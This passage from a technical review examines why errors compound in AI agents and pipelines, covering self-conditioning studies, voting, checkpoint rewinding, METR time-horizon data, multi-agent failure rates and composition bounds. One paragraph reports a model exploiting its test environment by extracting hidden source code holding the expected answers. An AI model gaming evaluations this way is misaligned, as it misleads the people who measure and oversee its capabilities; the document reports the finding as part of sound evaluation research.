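The projections don't follow from the law for any single value of r, because a success rate of 42% after 8 steps requires an r of about 0.90, while 24% after 100 steps requires about 0.986. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. One possible cause is that Mittal averaged the projected success rates of different models and tasks. For example, if 40% of the model-task combinations had an r of 0.995 and the rest had 0.35, the average r would be 0.61, and the average success rate would be 38% after 8 steps and 24% after 100. In that case, the projections would mostly reflect the share of easy combinations, and one could infer little about any particular agent from the average r.

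The results for individual models don't fit the law well either, although Mittal reports that a geometric curve fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. On the chain task, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 steps and 13% with 16, whereas the law predicts 76% (0.87²) for 16 steps. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% to zero, whereas the law predicts 45%. Qwen2.5-7B did better with 16 steps than with 4. The published percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs, and some of this irregularity may be chance. The abstract also wrongly claims that every model fell from near-perfect success. One model failed every run at every length, and another succeeded in only 20% of the shortest runs.

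More relevantly, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. The independent-steps model doesn't predict this fall. Self-conditioning would, but so would error propagation if Mittal compared each answer with the true state. After one wrong edit to a string, every later version of the string is wrong even if the model makes all the remaining edits correctly. Mittal's explanation of the string task, that one early wrong edit invalidates every later step, suggests that this happened. Separating the two effects would require a score like turn accuracy, which the data lack. Most of the models also date from 2024.

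### Removing the history

If errors in the context cause further errors, an engineer can delete the earlier ones. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in a non-thinking model's context, the model carried out the running-sum task for longer, and shorter windows worked better. This remedy is easy to apply, and it brings the model's inputs closer to the short, clean contexts of an ordinary test.

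It works because the last total contains everything the model needs from the past. In most tasks, the latest result leaves out something the model needs. For example, a user may say at the beginning that a flight must not leave before ten, and an agent can't follow that instruction if it no longer has that message in its context. Summaries can also omit such instructions, and *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) cites earlier work in which compressing the history silently dropped constraints the user had set.

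Mittal found that success declined faster as the number of steps grew when the context was shortened. In the instruction tasks, the model received either the full history or a summary of the current state plus only the recent turns. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third with the full history and by half with the shortened context. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, not the length of the context. But the shortened context also contained less information, so the comparison doesn't isolate length. A model with the full history can look up an earlier balance or detect that two totals conflict, whereas a model with the shortened context has to rely on the summary.

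Asking a model to check its history is an alternative to deleting that history. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total before each new addition and recalculate the full sum if necessary. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made mistakes in the checks. Checking a long calculation also requires a long calculation, so it is subject to the same weakness.

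### Very small steps and voting

Meyerson and colleagues took the removal of history much further in 2025. They used language models to solve a 20-disk version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs. The shortest solution has 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves, and their system completed it without an error. Each model call handled a single move, and the system chose between answers by voting. Every call received a short input of the same form, so the millionth call was much like the first. In effect, this made the induced distribution nearly the same as one the designers could test.

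Voting can greatly reduce the error rate here. Suppose each call gives the right move 99% of the time, all wrong answers are the same, and the system accepts the first move that leads by k votes. Then a wrong move wins with probability 1/(1 + 99^k). With k = 3, the system would average about one error over the whole puzzle and solve it without an error 34% of the time. With k = 4, it would succeed about 99% of the time, using about four calls per move, or 4.3 million in total.

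This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the model usually picks the wrong move at some position, adding votes makes that move more likely to win. One such position in every 10,000 would produce about 105 failures over the full puzzle. Sinha and colleagues also tried voting, but it helped only marginally. In their experiment, the calls for each turn shared the same history, so an earlier error could mislead all of them.

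Small steps alone may not help. When Sinha and colleagues divided the same additions into different numbers of turns, no division was consistently best. Qwen3-32B tended to do worse with many simple turns, and Gemma3-12B did worst with medium-sized turns. The experiment kept the history in the context, so smaller steps left more of the model's own answers there. The Hanoi system avoided this by not passing the history from one step to the next.

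The method needs a known procedure that someone can divide into pieces, a short description of the current state that includes everything important, and answers that a program can compare. Towers of Hanoi has all three, but a request to find out why a website is slow has none at the start, because each finding changes what the agent should do next. If one model writes the plan and others carry it out, an error in the plan affects every call.

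### Rewinding the agent and its files

An agent that works on files leaves errors in those files as well as in its context. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and workspace files before each decision by the model. When the agent decides that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores that checkpoint and adds the note to the context.

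In one example, an agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. When the agent continued from there, it could not recreate the original contents. Restarting restored the files but lost the repairs, and 26 new attempts all failed. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept its repairs, and used the right setting.

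Zhuang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.4 on MettleBench, their own collection of 82 engineering tasks. They also switched off one part of the system at a time.

| What the system does after a failure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continues from the current state | 62.2% |
| Restores context and files, adds a note | 87.8% |
| Restores files and adds a note, but keeps the context | 65.9% |
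| Restores context and adds a note, but keeps the files | 43.9% |
| Restores context and files, without a note | 51.2% |

Cleaning the context while keeping the files was worse than doing nothing, because the agent no longer knew about changes that were still in the workspace. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* reaches the same conclusion. It also notes that researchers had demonstrated self-conditioning only with edited histories and no environment, where a wrong record and a wrong state of the world can't occur separately.

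Restoring the files while keeping the context creates the opposite mismatch, because the context then describes changes that the system has undone. The 22-point gap between this version and the full system therefore doesn't measure self-conditioning alone. The version without a note probably scored low because the experimenters set the model to always choose its most likely output, so an agent that returned to the same context would tend to repeat its decision. The full system also restores familiar inputs, but it adds a note that should change the outcome.

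MettleBench suits this method because it contains many operations that destroy information, such as overwriting a source file, and because the agent receives a message after each submission saying which requirement it failed. Agents outside a benchmark often get no such message. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing collection of 89 tasks, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%, a difference of four tasks. The gain on MettleBench was also concentrated in tasks that took longer without rewinding.

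Most stuck agents still failed with AgentRewind. Starting from 50 failed runs, agents with AgentRewind completed 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for agents that continued with a prompt to try something different. The system can't undo an email, a payment or any other effect outside the workspace. Rewinding also requires extra model calls and storage. The experiments set no limit on steps or tokens, and the paper doesn't report token costs, so it's unclear how much of the gain other methods could have achieved with the same budget.

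### Training a model to recover

Developers can also train the model on inputs that contain errors, instead of keeping errors out of the input. Before doing this in *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) ran Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on two tool-use benchmarks and had a stronger model judge every step. About 84% of runs contained an error, and the agent later corrected only 19% of the faulty steps. Thinking versions of Qwen3 had resisted self-conditioning in the running-sum task, but this is compatible with the low correction rate because a model can avoid making new errors without repairing old ones.

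ReflectPO starts with several attempts by the model at the same task. It looks for points where attempts with the same beginning ended differently, and for loops of repeated actions. A stronger model then writes a hint about what went wrong. The system restores the environment to its state after the mistake, inserts the hint, and lets the agent continue. If the new attempt earns a higher reward than the original, training makes the new attempt's actions more likely. During this update, the system removes the hint from the context, so the model learns to recover without it.

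This is on-policy training, like DAgger, except that the stronger model gives only a hint and the learner has to find the right actions itself.

The average score of Qwen3-8B on the two benchmarks rose from 39.6 to 45.4, compared with 41.3 for Reinforce++, a standard reinforcement-learning method. About half of the advantage over Reinforce++ came from a better way of assigning credit to single actions, which raised the score to 43.2 without any recovery examples. The agent corrected a share of its faulty steps only 2.5 percentage points higher than with Reinforce++, so much of the improvement came from making fewer errors rather than correcting a larger share of them.

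Training of this kind requires environments that developers can save and restore, a reward for each completed task, and a stronger model to write the hints. Unlike voting and rewinding, it adds no computation when the agent runs. But it covers only the errors that the model made during training. The model makes different errors once it has changed, and a new tool or a different model earlier in the pipeline can produce histories that the training never included. After training with ReflectPO, the agent still left roughly four out of five faulty steps uncorrected.

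## What do success rates on long tasks and in multi-agent systems show about compounding?

Experiments with edited histories are rare because they need purpose-built tasks. Much more data exist on how often agents finish tasks of different lengths. These data seem to bear on compounding through the hazard rate, the chance that an agent fails at the next moment of a task given that it hasn't failed so far. The hazard rate should rise during a task if small mistakes lead the agent into unfamiliar situations, but it may stay level or fall if the agent repairs its mistakes.

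### LeCun's argument

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that models that write one token at a time can't be made reliable. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls exponentially with n. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

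This is the independent-steps model with tokens as steps. It assumes that e is constant and that errors are never repaired, but both assumptions are hard to satisfy at once. If "outside" means that no continuation could still lead to a correct answer, errors are permanent by definition. But then a wrong line in a calculation doesn't count as an error while the model can still correct it, so e is smaller than the rate of visible mistakes, and there is no obvious reason for it to be constant. If e is instead the rate of visible mistakes, errors can be repaired. In the disturbed-reasoning experiment described earlier, language models corrected or bypassed most of the errors.

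The conclusion changes if either assumption fails. For example, if the error probability at step t is 1/(t + 9)², it falls from 1% at the first step to 0.25% at the eleventh, and the whole answer has more than a 90% chance of being correct, however long it is. If a model instead makes a mistake at 1% of steps but has a 20% chance of repairing it at each later step, the probability that the answer ends with an unrepaired mistake never exceeds 4.8%.

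A weaker version of the argument holds. If each step has a fixed chance of an irreparable error, the success rate eventually falls exponentially. But at one such error per 10,000 steps, the success rate takes about 6,900 steps to halve. Writing one token at a time doesn't determine the rate of such errors. Under the assumptions of Foster and colleagues' theorem, a policy trained on enough demonstrations departs from the expert in at most 1% of trajectories, whatever their length.

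### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published the best-known data on long tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled people to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent about six times per task and fits the curve

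S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where S(t) is the success rate on tasks that take a person time t, and β sets how steeply it falls. The 50% time horizon is h, because S(h) is one half.

This time horizon measures human working time, whereas the horizon H in imitation learning counts steps. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. A two-hour task therefore has no fixed number of agent steps, so t is only a rough proxy for n in LeCun's formula.

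METR estimates a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The estimates also depend on the set of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured with the original set, TH1.0. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals.

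Cheating has become a further problem. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited the test environment, such as by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Success curves for the newest models may therefore reveal little about how errors accumulate.

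### A constant or a falling hazard rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard rate explains METR's original data. For each minute that a person would need, the agent has the same chance of failing, however far it has come. Its success rate is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

so h is a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The 80% horizon should be log 0.8 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59. That is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

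Ord read the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. This resembles LeCun's argument but contradicts the claim that the problem can't be fixed. METR's horizons had been doubling every seven months, so on Ord's reading the hazard rate had been halving every seven months.

Gus Hamilton then fitted the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), to METR's data, where s sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that this had changed his mind. He puts κ at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans.

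The difference is large away from the 50% horizon. With κ = 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would complete 20% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 6% under a constant hazard rate, but only 74% of half-hour tasks, compared with 84%. Its 99% horizon would be about six seconds instead of 1.7 minutes. The data can't confirm such extremes. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord notes that it puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher.

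Falling hazard rates within each task would be evidence against compounding, because an agent that had got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second. But METR's curve compares different tasks, and Ord had already pointed out in a 2025 footnote that tasks of unequal difficulty could produce the same pattern.

### Easy and hard tasks with constant hazard rates

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. An agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 40% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. Neither rate changes during a task.

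| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success, one run | Two runs of the same task both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 40% | 65% | 48.5% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 16% | 48.5% | 34.1% |
| 4 hours | 65.6% | 2.6% | 34.1% | 21.6% |
| 8 hours | 43.0% | 0.1% | 21.6% | 9.3% |

The average hazard rate falls from 35% in the first hour to 25% in the second, and to about 11% per hour between the fourth and the eighth. This happens because the long tasks that the agent completes are nearly all easy ones, so the average moves toward the hazard rate for easy tasks. An analyst who sees only the averages would wrongly conclude that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on.

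Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a single-author preprint from November, shows how general this problem is. In Zhao's model, the success probability on task i is

p_i = exp(−Z_i · (t_i/s)^k),

where t_i is the task's length and Z_i its difficulty. The exponent k describes how the hazard rate changes within a task, whereas Hamilton's κ describes the curve across tasks. Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with exponent κ can come from any k equal to κ or larger, given a suitable mix of difficulties. A κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with hazard rates that fall, stay constant or rise within tasks. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty with constant hazard rates, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.532, even lower than the value that convinced Ord.

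Repeated runs can show whether the hazard rate changes during a task. In the table, the probability that two runs of a two-hour task both succeed is 34.1%, the same as the probability that one run of a four-hour task succeeds. A constant hazard rate guarantees this match, because two two-hour runs expose the agent to the same total risk as one four-hour run at the same difficulty. If the hazard rate rose during tasks, the later hours of a long run would be riskier, so a single run shorter than four hours would carry the same risk as the two two-hour runs. Two runs of length t both succeed as often as one run of length 2^(1/k) · t. For a two-hour task, the matching length is 2.8 hours if k is 2 and eight hours if k is one half. The curves for one run and two runs are therefore 1/k doublings of task length apart, and a value of 1/k below 1 indicates a rising hazard rate.

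METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If all these tasks had the same constant hazard rate, six runs would all succeed on fewer than 7% of them. So the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty for the agent.

These figures also give a rough estimate of 1/k. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third, two runs both succeed with probability 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4, or about 42%. On METR's curve with β = 1, a single run succeeds 42% of the time on tasks 1.4 times as long as the 50% horizon. With a constant hazard rate, those tasks would have to be twice as long as the horizon. This puts 1/k at about 0.5, which suggests that the hazard rate rises.

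### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao made this comparison using METR's public records, which cover 170 tasks in TH1.0 and 228 in TH1.1. The releases share 155 tasks, so they don't independently confirm each other. The 95% interval for 1/k didn't lie entirely above 1 for any model, so the data offer no evidence that hazard rates fall within tasks, although they don't rule it out for every model.

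The next table shows how many models have an interval entirely below 1, which would indicate a rising hazard rate. It includes only models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes and enough data for the comparison.

| Data used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks on which METR timed people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

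For GPT-5, the estimate from different batches is 0.30 in TH1.0 (interval 0.12 to 0.54) and 0.45 in TH1.1 (interval 0.23 to 0.82). The TH1.1 results depend on where the human times come from. Across all eligible models, the median of 1/k is 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with only timed tasks, and 0.98 with only tasks whose times METR estimated. Both subsets give higher values than the full set, so mixing the two kinds of task may lower the estimate. But the sets of models also differ, and Zhao doesn't identify the cause.

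The analysis relies on several assumptions that, as Zhao acknowledges, the data can't verify:

- Runs of the same task are independent. Runs launched together might share a server fault, which would make their results agree and lower 1/k. The comparison between batches removes this problem only if different batches share no such faults.
- The mix of difficulties is the same at every task length.
- METR's decisions about which tasks to rerun don't distort that mix.
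- The success curve has the shape that METR fits.
- A two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

Random errors in the human times would probably raise 1/k and so hide a rising hazard rate. Zhao also tests many models and subsets without correcting for the number of tests. He discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding. The rule about two runs is easy to check by hand, but the empirical results need replication.

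### Why agreement between runs is ambiguous

Even if the estimates of 1/k are right, they may not show compounding. Suppose every hour of a task has a 30% chance of containing a step that the agent can never do, such as using a file format it can't read, and the agent does everything else perfectly. One run of a t-hour task then succeeds with probability 0.7^t. The probability that two runs of the same task both succeed is also 0.7^t, because the second run always repeats the result of the first. The curves coincide, so 1/k is zero, which in Zhao's model means the steepest possible rise in the hazard rate, even though the agent never makes a small mistake that leads to a larger one.

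This example violates the assumption about the mix of difficulties, because long tasks contain an impossible step more often than short ones. That seems realistic for software work. Zhao makes the related point that k above 1 may only mean that a task's difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a person needs to complete it.

The reanalysis therefore weakens Ord's second conclusion more than it supports the opposite one. A falling curve across tasks is poor evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they proceed. Runs of the same task agree strongly, which shows that much of the variation in success is between tasks. Compounding is only one possible reason the long tasks fail.

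### What the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Success rates for teams of agents raise the same problem. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team. Its current version covers 260 configurations, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents work separately and an aggregator joins their outputs. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs the other agents and checks their work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also allows some direct exchange between agents.

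The paper is often quoted for the finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These are trace-level factors. Kim and colleagues describe the trace-level factor as the extra computational work that results from coordination failures between agents, estimated from the tokens in the records of each run. The task-level factor is simpler:

task-level factor = share of tasks the team fails / share of tasks a single agent fails.

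Kim and colleagues put the task-level factors at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give slightly lower values, perhaps because they used a different averaging method.

| System | Success rate | Task-level factor calculated from it | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
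| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The single agent fails 53.4% of tasks, so a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. The factor of 17.2 therefore can't be a ratio of task failure rates.

The trace-level factor's largest value, for independent agents, also doesn't fit the factor's description well. These agents don't coordinate, and the paper reports a coordination-failure rate of 0% for them. They took 58% more turns than a single agent, which is hard to reconcile with a 17-fold increase in work. In the paper's regression, the trace-level factor had no significant effect on success by itself. Kim and colleagues conclude that other properties of the teams, especially efficiency and overhead, explain the differences better. The task-level factors are therefore a better guide to how often teams fail.

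The averages combine very different results from individual benchmarks. On financial analysis, which divides naturally into parallel parts, centralised teams failed 57% as often as single agents. On PlanCraft, a benchmark of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, independent teams failed 1.92 times as often as single agents. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration.

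### Can independent agents suffer from shift?

In the independent teams, the agents communicated only with the aggregator, so none could receive unfamiliar inputs from another agent. The aggregator joined their outputs without comparing them, so any mistake reached the final answer unchanged, which is error propagation rather than shift. If three agents each err independently on 20% of tasks and one error spoils the joint answer, the team fails 48.8% of the time, or 2.4 times as often as one agent. This kind of propagation can raise the failure rate at most in proportion to the number of agents.

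The error rates in the paper fit this explanation. Independent agents made logical contradictions at a rate of 16.8%, within the baseline range of 12.3 to 18.7%. Their rates of numerical errors and context omissions also stayed within the baseline ranges. If unfamiliar inputs had been making the agents perform worse, at least some of these rates would probably have risen.

Shift could still arise in other ways. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total budget, so each agent in a team had fewer steps and might have had to answer from an unfinished search. If agents work on the same files, one may find changes that another has made. An aggregator that interprets several reports, instead of just joining them, could receive combinations that tests on single reports did not include.

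Agents in centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams read one another's messages, so shift between agents is possible, but the success rates show little sign of it. On PlanCraft, single agents succeeded in 56.8% of tasks and the three communicating teams in 28.2 to 34.6%. Independent teams, whose agents read nothing from their peers, did worst, at 17.0%. Messages may still have harmed some decisions, but they also let agents correct one another, and a success rate shows only the net effect.

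### An experiment that holds difficulty fixed

METR's data contain each task at only one length, so they can't show whether an agent fails late in a task because of what it did earlier. Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on nested prefixes of the same task, for example the first 30 minutes, the first hour and the first two hours. This would show how the hazard rate changes within a task without relying on the prefix assumption. But later steps may be harder, so the experiment also has to vary how the agent arrives at a given step.

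An experimenter could start a late step from two kinds of state. One is a reference state with correct earlier work, matching files, and a history of the usual length and format. The other comes from the agent's own earlier runs, including those that went wrong. The experimenter would grade the step against both its input and the original task. The results would differ depending on what causes late failures.

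| Cause of late failures | From reference states | From the agent's own states |
|---|---|---|
| Later steps are harder | Many errors | About as many errors |
| Error propagation | Few errors | Right for the input received, but wrong for the original task |
| Composition-induced shift | Few errors | More errors even for the input received |

A higher error rate in the last case could mean that the agent's own states are unfamiliar to it, or that they are difficult for anyone, as when the agent has overwritten a project's source files. Giving the same states to skilled people would help distinguish these explanations. In a team of agents, the experimenter could replace a peer's messages with checked messages of similar length, while keeping the task, budget and files the same.

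Such a test would need about 430 runs from each kind of state to detect a drop in a step's success rate from 95% to 90% with the usual statistical power of 80%. METR's standard is six runs per task.

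## Which guarantees survive when modules are composed?

Testing one step of an agent's task from several kinds of starting state can take hundreds of runs, and engineers would have to repeat the tests after every upstream change. They could skip much of this work if they knew which results still hold after composition. Whether a result holds depends mostly on which inputs it covers.

### All inputs, some inputs or an average

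A universal guarantee covers every input, so it survives composition. For example, a correct sorting program sorts any list it receives, including lists produced by other programs.

A conditional guarantee holds for every input in a stated set. For example, a division program that is correct for every nonzero divisor stays correct in a larger system if the modules before it never pass it a zero divisor. Assume-guarantee contracts state such conditions explicitly.

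A distributional guarantee covers only average behavior, such as an error rate of at most 1% under P. It carries over if the induced distribution Q equals P or is close to it. Even an error rate of zero under P is only a distributional guarantee, because the module may still fail on any set of inputs that has probability zero under P. Almost-sure equality, which is used in probability theory and category theory, has the same limitation.

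A guarantee of a low error rate under every distribution is also a universal guarantee. Q could put all its probability on a single input x, so err(Q) is at most 1% for every Q only if e(x) is at most 1% for every x.

Accuracy tests of learned modules give distributional guarantees. If 1,000 inputs drawn from P produce no errors, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that err(P) is below about 0.3%, because 0.997^1000 is about 5%. But she learns almost nothing about a kind of input that P produces once in a million draws. A programmer can prove that a sorting program works on all lists, because "sorted" has an exact definition and the code is short enough to reason about. A "good translation" has no such definition, and a neural network's weights are much harder to reason about.

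### Privacy and cryptography

Differential privacy limits what the output of a calculation can reveal about any one person in the data. A randomised algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and y that differ in one person's record and any set S of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S].

For example, survey participants might flip a coin, answer truthfully on tails, and on heads flip again to decide between "yes" and "no". A person whose true answer is yes then says "yes" with probability 3/4, and a person whose true answer is no says it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

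Differential privacy composes because it holds for every dataset. Publishing the results of an ε₁-private and an ε₂-private algorithm is (ε₁ + ε₂)-private, even if the second algorithm uses the first one's output. *The Role of Interactivity in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) states that the second algorithm must be private for every value the first one's output can take. Any further processing that doesn't use the data again preserves the guarantee. According to *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024), composition also covers mechanisms that release learned models. A model's training data can therefore stay private even in a pipeline where the model's accuracy drops sharply.

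Average-case versions of privacy don't compose in this way. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) shows this with two algorithms. The data x consist of one value per person, each +1 or −1 at random. The first algorithm publishes a noisy copy of x in which each value is correct with probability (1 + ε)/2. The second takes a guess v from the user and publishes the whole dataset if the correlation between v and x exceeds ε/2, and nothing otherwise.

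With 10,000 people and ε = 0.1, a guess made without access to the data has a correlation with it above the threshold of 0.05 about three times in ten million, so the second algorithm is private on average. But the first algorithm's output has a correlation of about 0.1 with the data. Given that output as the guess, the second algorithm reveals the whole dataset almost every time. This is an extreme composition-induced shift, because the first algorithm produces the otherwise very rare inputs on which the second fails.

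Cryptographers had a similar problem with protocols that were secure in isolation but could fail when combined with others. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2000) defines security so that a protocol remains secure "within any context", including alongside any number of other protocols under an attacker's control. Roughly, the definition requires that no surrounding system can distinguish the protocol from an ideal version of it. Designers can then analyse a large system as if its parts were ideal and substitute the real protocols afterwards.

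Each substitution may add a small error. *General Security Definition and Composability for Quantum & Classical Protocols* proves a composition theorem in which the security error of the whole protocol is the sum of the errors of its parts. The sum is hard to use in settings where those errors depend on the surroundings.

### The chain bound

A similar sum holds for learned modules, with averages in place of worst cases. Suppose a pipeline has n modules, and each has a reference module that defines how it should behave. Run the reference modules one after another on the system's real tasks and record the input that each one receives. Let e_i be the total variation distance between the outputs of real module i and reference module i on the same input, averaged over the recorded inputs. The chain bound states that

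TV(real pipeline's output, reference pipeline's output) ≤ e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n.

The proof uses the fact that processing can't increase total variation distance. If two input distributions are a distance d apart, we can draw one input from each so that the two are identical with probability 1 − d. A module treats identical inputs identically, so its outputs can be drawn so that they differ with probability at most d.

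Let D_i be the distance between the two pipelines after i modules, and consider a hybrid that runs the reference modules up to i − 1 and then real module i. The hybrid differs from the reference pipeline only in its last module, which receives the recorded inputs, so the two are at most e_i apart. The hybrid and the real pipeline both end with real module i, and their inputs to it are D_{i−1} apart, so their outputs are at most D_{i−1} apart. By the triangle inequality, D_i ≤ e_i + D_{i−1}. Both pipelines start with the same tasks, so D_0 = 0, and summing these inequalities gives the bound.

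For five modules, each with an e_i of 1%, the bound on the pipeline's departure from the reference is 5%. If the modules depart from their references independently, and nothing later corrects a departure, the pipeline departs in 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%, of runs, so the bound is nearly exact. With 100 such modules, the bound reaches 100% and is useless.

The bound also applies to the rate of wrong answers. The proof works for each task separately, so averaging over tasks shows that the real pipeline's rate exceeds the reference pipeline's by at most e_1 + … + e_n.

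The bound has no term for unfamiliar inputs because a real module can receive one only after an earlier module has departed from its reference, and the bound already counts that run as a failure. The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning counts first mistakes in the same way, but it has another factor of H because an agent can be penalized at every step after its first mistake.

### What the chain bound requires

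The first requirement is a reference module. For a module that sorts messages into categories, the reference can be the correct category, and e_i is then the ordinary error rate. A translation module has no single correct output to serve as the reference, because a sentence has many good translations. If a team uses a trusted older model instead, e_i could be close to 1, because two models that write equally well rarely give the same texts the same probabilities. A tester also can't estimate this distance by sampling if nearly every text appears only once. As with the distance bound, a coarse summary of the texts would help only if it captured everything the later modules respond to.

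The tests must also use the inputs that each module receives in the reference pipeline. In speech translation, if the reference recogniser is perfect, the translator's test set should consist of accurate transcripts of what users say. If a tester used written articles instead, the distance bound would require adding the total variation distance between articles and transcripts, which is probably close to 1.

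The tester doesn't need transcripts with recognition errors, but the recogniser's error rate e_1 must then include every error, even harmless ones. If the recogniser has a 5% chance of getting each word wrong, independently of the others, about 64% of 20-word sentences contain an error. The bound on the pipeline's error rate is therefore at least 64%, although the translator may handle most of these sentences correctly.

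Engineers can also measure e_i on inputs from the real pipeline. The same proof works with a hybrid that runs the real modules up to i − 1 and then reference module i. Real inputs are easier to collect because the system can log them, but they change whenever an upstream module changes. Reference inputs change only if the tasks or reference modules change, so engineers who use them can test each module separately.

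Replacing a module is safe only if the new one closely matches the same reference. Suppose the reference writes dates as "7 October 2026", and the current module matches it 99% of the time. The team can substitute any other module that matches the reference 99% of the time without retesting the rest of the pipeline. But a module that writes "2026-10-07" may be just as accurate and never match the reference. Its mismatch rate e_i is then 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. The team could make the new format the reference, but it would then have to retest the downstream modules on that format.

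### Steps that shrink differences

In a loop of 1,000 steps, the chain bound is useless even if e_i is only 0.1%. A better bound is available if each step shrinks differences. The Dobrushin coefficient c of a module is the largest total variation distance between its output distributions for any two inputs. It always lies between 0 and 1, as *A central limit theorem for temporally non-homogenous Markov chains* (2015) notes. When two input distributions pass through the module, the distance between them shrinks to at most c times what it was. The recursion becomes

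D_i ≤ e + c · D_{i−1}.

With e = 1% and c = 0.5, the bound is 1% after one step, 1.5% after two and 1.75% after three, and it never reaches 2%. In general, the error stays below e · (1 + c + c² + …) = e/(1 − c), however long the loop runs.

*Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein distance* (Rudolf and Schweizer, 2015) proves bounds for algorithms that sample from a complicated distribution by repeating a random step. With large datasets, the exact step can be too slow, so statisticians replace it with an approximation. The bounds limit how far the results can drift because of this replacement, as measured by the Wasserstein distance.

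Their simplest bound takes e to be the largest error over all inputs, so the average error on a test set isn't enough. A more general version allows larger errors in remote states if the approximate process tends to return from them. They show that their bound can't be improved in general. For example, suppose a step should halve a number x but returns 0.5x + 0.01. Starting from 0, the correct process stays at 0 and the faulty one approaches 0.02, which is exactly e/(1 − c).

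A process that erases the effects of its errors this way also erases information about its task. With c = 0.5, the output distributions from any two starting inputs differ by at most 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, after ten steps, so the pipeline would give nearly the same answer to every question.

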